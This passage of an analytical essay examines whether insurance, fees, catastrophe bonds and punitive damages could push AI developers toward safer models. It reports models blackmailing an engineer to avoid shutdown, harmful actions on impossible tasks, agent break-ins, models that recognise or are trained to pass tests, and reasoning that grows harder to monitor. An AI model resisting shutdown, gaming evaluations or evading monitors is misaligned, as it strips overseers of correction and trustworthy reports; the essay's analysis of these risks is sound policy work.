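Reti and Weil suggest that a measurable event could trigger a transfer of the money into a holding account, and a court would later decide whether to release it. One reader of their article asked how these rules would treat an AI system that tricked a person into helping it, or several systems from different developers that worked together. Another objected that the worst catastrophes would leave no courts and no industry to measure.

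An AI disaster would also probably lower technology share prices just as bondholders lost their money, whereas an earthquake has little effect on most share prices. Investors may therefore want a higher coupon than they do on bonds for natural disasters, though Reti and Weil point out that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. Reti and Weil add that if the bonds didn't sell, it might be a sign that the danger was greater than developers admitted. But investors might also avoid the bonds because they didn't trust the payout rule.

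### Fees set by a survey of experts

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure AI developers against disasters too large for the private market and charge them a fee before each large training run. Developers above a certain level of computing power would have to take part. Because they would pay in advance, the fee could account for even disasters that left no courts to hold them liable, such as human extinction. For those disasters, the fee would work as a tax on risk rather than as insurance, since the government couldn't compensate anyone afterward.

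If experts thought that training B added a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion disaster, the fee would be $10 million. The estimate would come from a regular survey of independent experts and the developers. Trout wants to include the developers because they have the best information, but they also have the most to gain from low estimates.

His solution is a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everybody else will answer. An answer earns more money if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

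score for an answer = log(share of people who gave it / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean, and people can earn a separate reward for accurate predictions. The method works because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Suppose experts have to say whether a model is dangerous. Each knows beforehand that either 60% or 20% of them will privately think it is, and that the two cases are equally likely. An expert who thinks the model is dangerous will see a three in four chance of the 60% case and expect half of the experts to agree with her. One who thinks it is safe will expect only a third to call it dangerous.

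| What the expert believes | Expected score for saying "dangerous" | Expected score for saying "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| Safe | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Each expert does best by answering honestly if the others do too. A developer facing a $10 million fee might still lie, because a lower fee would be worth much more to it than a small survey reward. Trout suggests making the reward much larger, or ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. In the second case, developers would still gain if they all agreed to give low estimates, so he would fine them for colluding and reward whistleblowers. He would also have independent experts greatly outnumber developers.

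The survey rewards experts for honesty rather than accuracy, because nobody will find out the true chance of a one-in-a-million disaster. If every expert honestly made the same mistake, the fee would be wrong. Trout acknowledges that the method needs further testing.

It is also unclear how the fee would distinguish A from B. Trout criticises the government's old fees for nuclear plants because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, which gave owners no reason to reduce risk in other ways. Yet he recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, and his sample question is how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of it. If A and B needed the same amount, their fees would be the same, so the fee would discourage very large training runs but give a developer no reason to choose A. Asking experts to judge each model after seeing its test results could fix this.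 If they put A's chance of disaster at one in ten million, its fee would be $1 million, a saving of $9 million.

Trout proposes spending the fees on safety research through a matching formula called quadratic financing. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If one developer gives a project $4 million, the project gets $4 million. If four developers give $1 million each, it gets $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. Research that many developers find useful therefore gets the most public money.

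### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes that ordinary courts award punitive damages for near misses. The damages would equal the expected harm from disasters that nobody could have compensated.

Suppose B also has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster, an expected harm of $10 million a year. If B has a near miss once every 200 years on average, punitive damages must be $2 billion per near miss to match that expected harm. If it has one every 20 years, they must be $200 million. The figures in the table are for near misses that do little damage themselves.

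| Near misses | Punitive damages for each | Average yearly payment, developer with $200 million | Average yearly payment, developer with $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 200 years | $2 billion | $1 million | $5 million |
| One in 20 years | $200 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| One in 2 years | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |

The method works best when small warning incidents are common, because even a developer with limited money can then pay the full amount. Weil would also put more of the damages on incidents whose prevention would make the disaster less likely. A developer that had to pay $200 million for a break-in would work on the tendency that caused it, which would also reduce the larger danger.

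Under Weil's proposal, punitive damages would apply only to harm above what developers can insure. Courts would begin with a low threshold and raise it for a developer that could show it had, for example, a $100 billion policy. Losses below the threshold would fall under ordinary compensation, which would encourage developers and insurers to find out how much cover the market could provide.

American law puts several obstacles in the way of Weil's plan. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which would excuse a developer that had followed standard practice. Constitutional due process also limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation, and the Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be acceptable. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, the court could probably add no more than about $90 million,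 less than half of the $200 million that B's developer should pay. For most of the 2026 break-ins, which did little measurable damage, the limit would be much lower. Trout warns that the plan would require a major change across tort law.

Juries would also have to guess the chance of a disaster that had never happened. Weil replies that juries already set damages for pain and suffering, and that their guesses can be inaccurate as long as they aren't biased, because a developer only needs to expect to pay roughly the right amount on average.

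This is less reassuring when guesses differ by powers of ten. Suppose half of all juries think that B's yearly chance of disaster is one in 100,000 and half think it is one in ten million. The true figure is one in a million, so both are off by a factor of ten. For a near miss that happens every 20 years, the awards would be $2 billion and $20 million. A rich developer would expect to pay about $1 billion per near miss, about five times what it should. A developer with $200 million would expect to pay $110 million, a little over half of what it should, because it couldn't pay the larger award in full.

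Trout also argues that developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than precautions, because the link between a precaution and a jury's award is so uncertain. An insurer could turn the occasional large award into a yearly premium, but some states don't allow insurance against punitive damages. Developers could also move to a country with weaker liability rules. Weil acknowledges that victims might then struggle to collect, and suggests treaties under which countries enforce one another's judgments.

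He also concedes that the method fails if a catastrophe comes without warning. An AI system might cause no suspicious incidents before a single enormous failure, particularly if the dangerous situation was new. Courts would then have no near miss for which to charge B the $10 million a year, and they would be unable to collect it after the disaster.

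## Whether the price changes what AI systems are disposed to do

A bill for rare failures changes an AI system only if it goes to someone who can choose a different system, and only if doing so costs less than the other ways of reducing the bill. Several of those other ways leave the dangerous disposition unchanged.

### How big the difference has to be

B earns its developer $2 million a year more than A, and A's expected loss is $4.5 million a year lower. Let s be the share of the $1 billion loss that an insurance policy covers, and w the share of the true difference in risk that the premium reflects. If the insurer charges one pooled price, w is 0. If it knows each system's exact chance of failure, w is 1. Leaving loadings aside, B's premium exceeds A's by s × w × $4.5 million, so the premium makes the developer choose A only if

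s × w × 4.5 > 2, or s × w > 0.44

The premium has to reflect more than 44% of the true difference if the policy covers the full loss, and 89% if it covers half. Below about $444 million of cover, even a perfect premium isn't enough, and the largest specialist policies cover at most $50 million.

The accuracy of the insurer's test determines w. If half of all systems are B and the test is right a fraction q of the time, then w = (2q − 1)². Errors lower w in two ways. They make the insurer trust the test less, so it changes the price less after each result, and they give some systems the wrong rating. A test that is right 80% of the time gives a w of only 0.36.

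| Test is right | w | Smallest policy that makes the developer choose A | The same with a 50% loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 0.36 | None | $823 million |
| 85% | 0.49 | $907 million | $605 million |
| 90% | 0.64 | $694 million | $463 million |
| 95% | 0.81 | $549 million | $366 million |
| 100% | 1 | $444 million | $296 million |

The loading helps because it magnifies the gap between the two premiums, though it also makes cover dearer for everyone.

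The formula leaves out the share of the loss, r, that the developer would pay itself. Including it changes the condition to s × w + r > 0.44. For a developer with $200 million and a $50 million policy, the left side is at most 0.25, so the developer picks B. A developer with $1 billion and the same policy would pay the other $950 million itself, so it picks A whatever the insurer charges. Cover that is both large and badly priced weakens the incentive to pick A the most, because it reduces r to zero while s × w stays close to zero.

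### When one company pays and another chooses

Suppose 100 deployers use the system and each gains $20,000 a year from choosing B, which accounts for the extra $2 million. One developer sells both A and B and pays for the insurance, which costs $45,000 a year more for each customer that uses B. If the developer adds that $45,000 to B's price, each deployer picks A, because the increase is larger than the gain. If it spreads the cost over all its contracts, each deployer picks B.

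A developer has good reason to charge riskier customers more, provided it can see what they are doing. It knows which model a customer has bought, but much less about whether the customer has given an agent company passwords or stopped reading the agent's requests for approval. Those choices also affect how often dangerous situations arise.

In the reverse case, the deployers pay and the developer chooses. The cyber insurer Cowbell has announced a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). A business of that size can't make a frontier developer retrain a model, but it can change supplier. If insurance cost $45,000 a year less with A, B's developer would lose all 100 deployers, because each would give up B's $20,000 advantage for the larger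 saving. An insurer could also test each model once and use the result for thousands of customers.

This works only if insurers rate the models and someone sells model A. An insurer that excludes failures of the underlying model, as Trout and colleagues recommend for now, has no reason to rate it. If every frontier developer sells a model like B, deployers just pay more.

### Cheaper ways to shrink the bill

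A developer facing the full price will look for the least expensive way to reduce it. The table compares some options, in millions of dollars a year, for a developer that is fully insured at an accurate price or can pay the whole loss itself. The costs and effects are invented.

| Response | Cost of the response | Expected bill afterwards | Developer's total | Expected harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
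| Keep B and do nothing | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Switch to A | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Keep B and fight the lawsuit | 0.15 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 5 |
| Keep B and move 60% of the loss to deployers | 0.1 | 2 | 2.1 | 5 |
| Keep B and block the riskiest uses | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Keep B and train it to pass the insurer's test | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 5 |

Every response in the last four rows beats switching to A, and only one of those four makes anybody safer.

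Legal defence is unusually cheap when failures are rare, because the developer pays for precautions every year but pays lawyers only after a failure. A $30 million defence that cuts the victims' chance of winning by 70% costs B's developer an average of $150,000 a year. The insurer will often support this spending, much as insurers covering discrimination claims coached employers on how to avoid lawsuits.

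Developers can shift the loss to customers by contract at even less cost, and OpenAI's terms already make customers responsible for what its agents do on their behalf. This shift matters less if deployers buy insurance priced according to the model they use, because a developer whose model costs more to insure then loses sales.

Blocking the riskiest uses is a legitimate response. If 80% of the dangerous situations arise in a small part of the work, such as tasks with access to live networks, blocking that part cuts B's chance of failure to 1 in 1,000. In the example, this is better for society than switching to A, because the total cost is $1.5 million instead of $2.5 million. But the developer has to block the use in its software, since forbidding it in the terms of service mainly provides a legal argument. Blocking also leaves B's disposition in place, so it could show up if a later product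 lifts the restriction.

Of the responses in the table, training a model to pass the insurer's test is the cheapest for the developer and the worst for everyone else. It misleads the insurer about the risk, as a model that recognises tests does, except that here the developer has caused the problem, perhaps unintentionally. A team that keeps training until the score improves may sincerely believe that it has fixed the system.

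### Hidden small incidents

Insurers and courts that can't observe B's disposition will rely on near misses, which gives developers a reason to have fewer of them on record. Suppose an insurer that learns of a minor break-in raises the premium by $2 million a year for three years. Reporting the break-in then costs the developer $6 million. If a hidden break-in has a 20% chance of being discovered, the penalty for hiding it would have to exceed $30 million for reporting to cost less on average.

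According to the think tank LawAI, most organisations that didn't have to report ransomware, espionage and similar cyberattacks kept them quiet because they feared lawsuits, regulators and damage to their reputations. CSIS wants a federal agency to run a database of AI incidents like the one for aviation, but an insurer would still need to know which of its customers had each incident.

An honest developer can do similar damage by fixing the wrong thing. Suppose 90% of B's minor incidents are unauthorised emails and 10% are break-ins that follow an impossible task. If the developer adds a filter that blocks the emails, an insurer that counts incidents will cut the premium. But if the $1 billion failure would come from the tendency behind the break-ins, it is just as likely as before, and the insurer now has much less evidence of the risk.

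Gabriel Weil accepts that liability could push companies to eliminate warning incidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe much. He would therefore make the charge for each incident depend heavily on its elasticity, which measures how far preventing that kind of incident would also prevent the catastrophe. If halving the break-ins makes the catastrophe 40% less likely, the elasticity is 40/50, or 0.8. For the emails, it is zero. Under his plan for punitive damages after near misses, the developer would save a lot by dealing with the break-ins but nothing by filtering emails.

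The formula points in the right direction, but estimating the elasticity requires knowing which small incidents share a cause with a disaster that has never happened. Weil is too optimistic about this when he argues that the precautions against insurable and catastrophic losses are largely the same. He is probably right about the three he names: protection against model theft, stronger containment, and closer monitoring of agents. A well-sealed test environment, for example, contains a model regardless of why it tries to get out. A filter that stops one visible kind of misbehaviour doesn't offer this general protection, and it is usually cheaper.

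### Can training remove a rare disposition?

So far we have assumed that the developer can switch to A whenever the price makes it worthwhile. In practice the developer may have only B, and may need to train it further to turn it into A.

Anthropic has studied how far such training carries over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) examines a failure in Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing to misbehave in very similar dilemmas reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1%.

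An insurer that relied on this test would have offered a large discount. But in a broader audit of situations unlike the training examples, the model trained on the dilemmas had hardly improved. The researchers warn that such training makes misbehaviour harder for a developer to detect without making it much rarer overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

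Other training carried over better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice. This set was about 28 times smaller than the large set of dilemmas, but it matched the improvement on the blackmail test and did best on the broad audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement persisted through later training.

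These results suggest that a developer can shift dispositions it hasn't specifically tested, but they don't show that it can remove one. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out situations in which Claude would take harmful action that their tests would miss. Such a situation soon came up when Mythos 5 faced a task with no permitted solution and did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Anthropic had probably applied these methods to Mythos 5, because it had applied them to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

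Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was more pessimistic in December. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It is also hard to tell from the outside which kind of training a model has had. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models given identical final training could end up with different values, depending on earlier training on documents about how they should behave. An underwriter who inspected only the final stage would have rated the two models the same.

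In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced the targeted failures and still worked on a test the agents hadn't optimised for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Once a public test exists for a failure, reducing it may soon be cheap enough that even a modest premium difference could pay for the work. But all ten failures already had public tests, so the result may not extend to B's disposition, which has none.

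The price also has less effect when a developer doubts that training will work. Suppose retraining B costs $2 million a year and has a chance g of carrying over to the dangerous situation, making B as safe as A. The developer expects to save g × $4.5 million, so it should pay for the training only if g exceeds 44%. Training on copies of a known test probably has a lower chance than that, but teaching broader principles might reach it. An insurer could encourage developers to teach broader principles by basing its discount on how the system behaves in situations the developer has never seen, and by changing those situations before each renewal.

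### When the disposition stays

If a developer can't remove the disposition, a price can still affect when the developer sells the system, who may use it and how closely someone monitors it.

The most direct effect is delay. Weil argues that a company forced to slow down because it can't afford its premium is "the system working". Suppose B earns $10 million a year before its annual premium of $5 million and stays on sale for two years, so the developer makes $10 million. If the developer waits a year until researchers know how to build A, it earns $8 million a year, pays an annual premium of $0.5 million, and makes $15 million over two years of sales. Waiting is more profitable, even after allowing for a year's interest. But if half its customers go to a rival in the meantime, the developer makes only $7.5 million by waiting, so it sells B now.

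Imperfect monitoring can still be worth more than it costs. One of Anthropic's product safeguards would have blocked two of its first three break-ins. If a monitor caught two thirds of B's failures, it would cut the expected loss by $3.3 million a year, though three incidents are far too few to establish that rate. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning may become less effective as models change. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. A discount for monitoring should therefore shrink unless the developer shows that the monitor still works on each new model.

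According to EconoTimes, Anthropic says in its share filing that it may delay or restrict a model, or decide not to release it, if tests or monitoring show that it needs more work. The company also warns investors that these choices could damage its competitive position. An insurance premium would add a cost to releasing a model without delay or restrictions.

### Weights, borders and short-lived models

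Some AI systems are hard to price. When a developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run a copy, and the developer can't fix or withdraw those copies later. If people use copies of B for five years, the expected harm is $25 million, but a yearly policy collects $5 million and the developer can then stop buying cover. An insurer or regulator would have to charge for the copies' whole life on the day of release, so the reassessment that Weil wants when a developer publishes weights would have to happen before release.

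Publishing the weights can also narrow the difference between A and B, because anyone who has them can retrain the model and, on purpose or by accident, remove whatever made A safer. If that happened to half the copies of A, its expected loss would rise to $2.75 million a year. Choosing A would then save only $2.25 million, and the premium would have to reflect 89% of the difference instead of 44%.

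Developers abroad can sell to local customers without buying local insurance, unless the law makes cover a condition of sale. Such a condition can't apply to weights that people download free, because there is no sale. Charging only domestic developers can still help. If the charge moves them from B to A but 30% of their customers leave for a foreign system as risky as B, expected harm falls from $5 million to $1.85 million a year. If the foreign system is four times as risky as B, the charge raises expected harm once more than about 23% of customers leave. A country considering a mandate should therefore ask how dangerous the alternatives are as well as how many customers would switch to them.

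Developers also replace their models every few months, often before any claims arrive, so only a charge based on inspecting each model while it is on sale can influence that model. If a proper test costs a fixed $1 million per model and the developer releases four models a year, testing costs $4 million a year, more than the $2.5 million society gains from choosing A over B. Insurers could save money by testing only what has changed, but training can alter behaviour in situations that nobody meant to affect.

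### Races for market share

Competition can lead developers to choose B even when its premium is accurate. So far, the $2 million that B earns has been new value, and the full price is enough to make the developer choose A. Suppose instead that there are two developers, and that whichever one offers B alone also takes $20 million a year of business from the other. The accurate premium for B is $4.5 million higher than for A, so the first developer to switch gains $17.5 million a year. The other would then gain just as much by following. Both therefore choose B, and each ends up with its original market share but $2.5 million a year worse off than if both had kept A.

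To prevent this, the premiums would have to differ by more than $22 million a year, nearly five times the difference in expected harm, and no insurer competing for business could charge that much extra.

People in the industry describe their situation similarly. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure was one reason developers pushed ahead with technology they thought could cause human extinction. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will not slow development on its own, and that it will lose to rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. A company that believes this won't fall behind its rivals to save $4.5 million.

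Shared conditions of coverage work better here than prices. If one insurer covered every frontier developer and required the same precaution from all of them, no developer would lose customers to the others by taking it. This is a stronger argument for Trout's proposed mutual than accurate premiums would be. The mutual's conditions would still not bind developers in other countries, and the developers that owned it might prefer conditions that none of them found burdensome.

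### Has it happened yet?

There seems to be no documented case of an AI company changing or withholding a system to get insurance or a lower premium. Such a case could have gone unreported, since companies rarely publish their negotiations with insurers and the specialist market is only a few years old.

The nearest example is ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents. It was the first voice AI company to get both AI insurance and AIUC-1, the certificate from Trout's employer. According to ElevenLabs, the standard has 51 requirements and involves testing agents with thousands of simulated attacks. The process reportedly includes fixing the problems testers find, so the agents may well have changed. If so, insurance probably helped, but the company also had a commercial reason to make the changes, since it advertises the certificate to large customers who want reassurance. Simulated attacks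 are also better at finding weaknesses that attackers commonly exploit than at finding a disposition like B's.

According to Rooprai and Saini's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), cyber insurers were adapting their policies within six weeks of the Hugging Face disclosure. New policy wording can settle who pays for a break-in without making break-ins less likely.

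In 2026, OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic said it would no longer trade safety for usability as it had with Mythos 5. Both decisions followed incidents that the companies had already had to explain publicly, and neither attributed its decision to an insurer.
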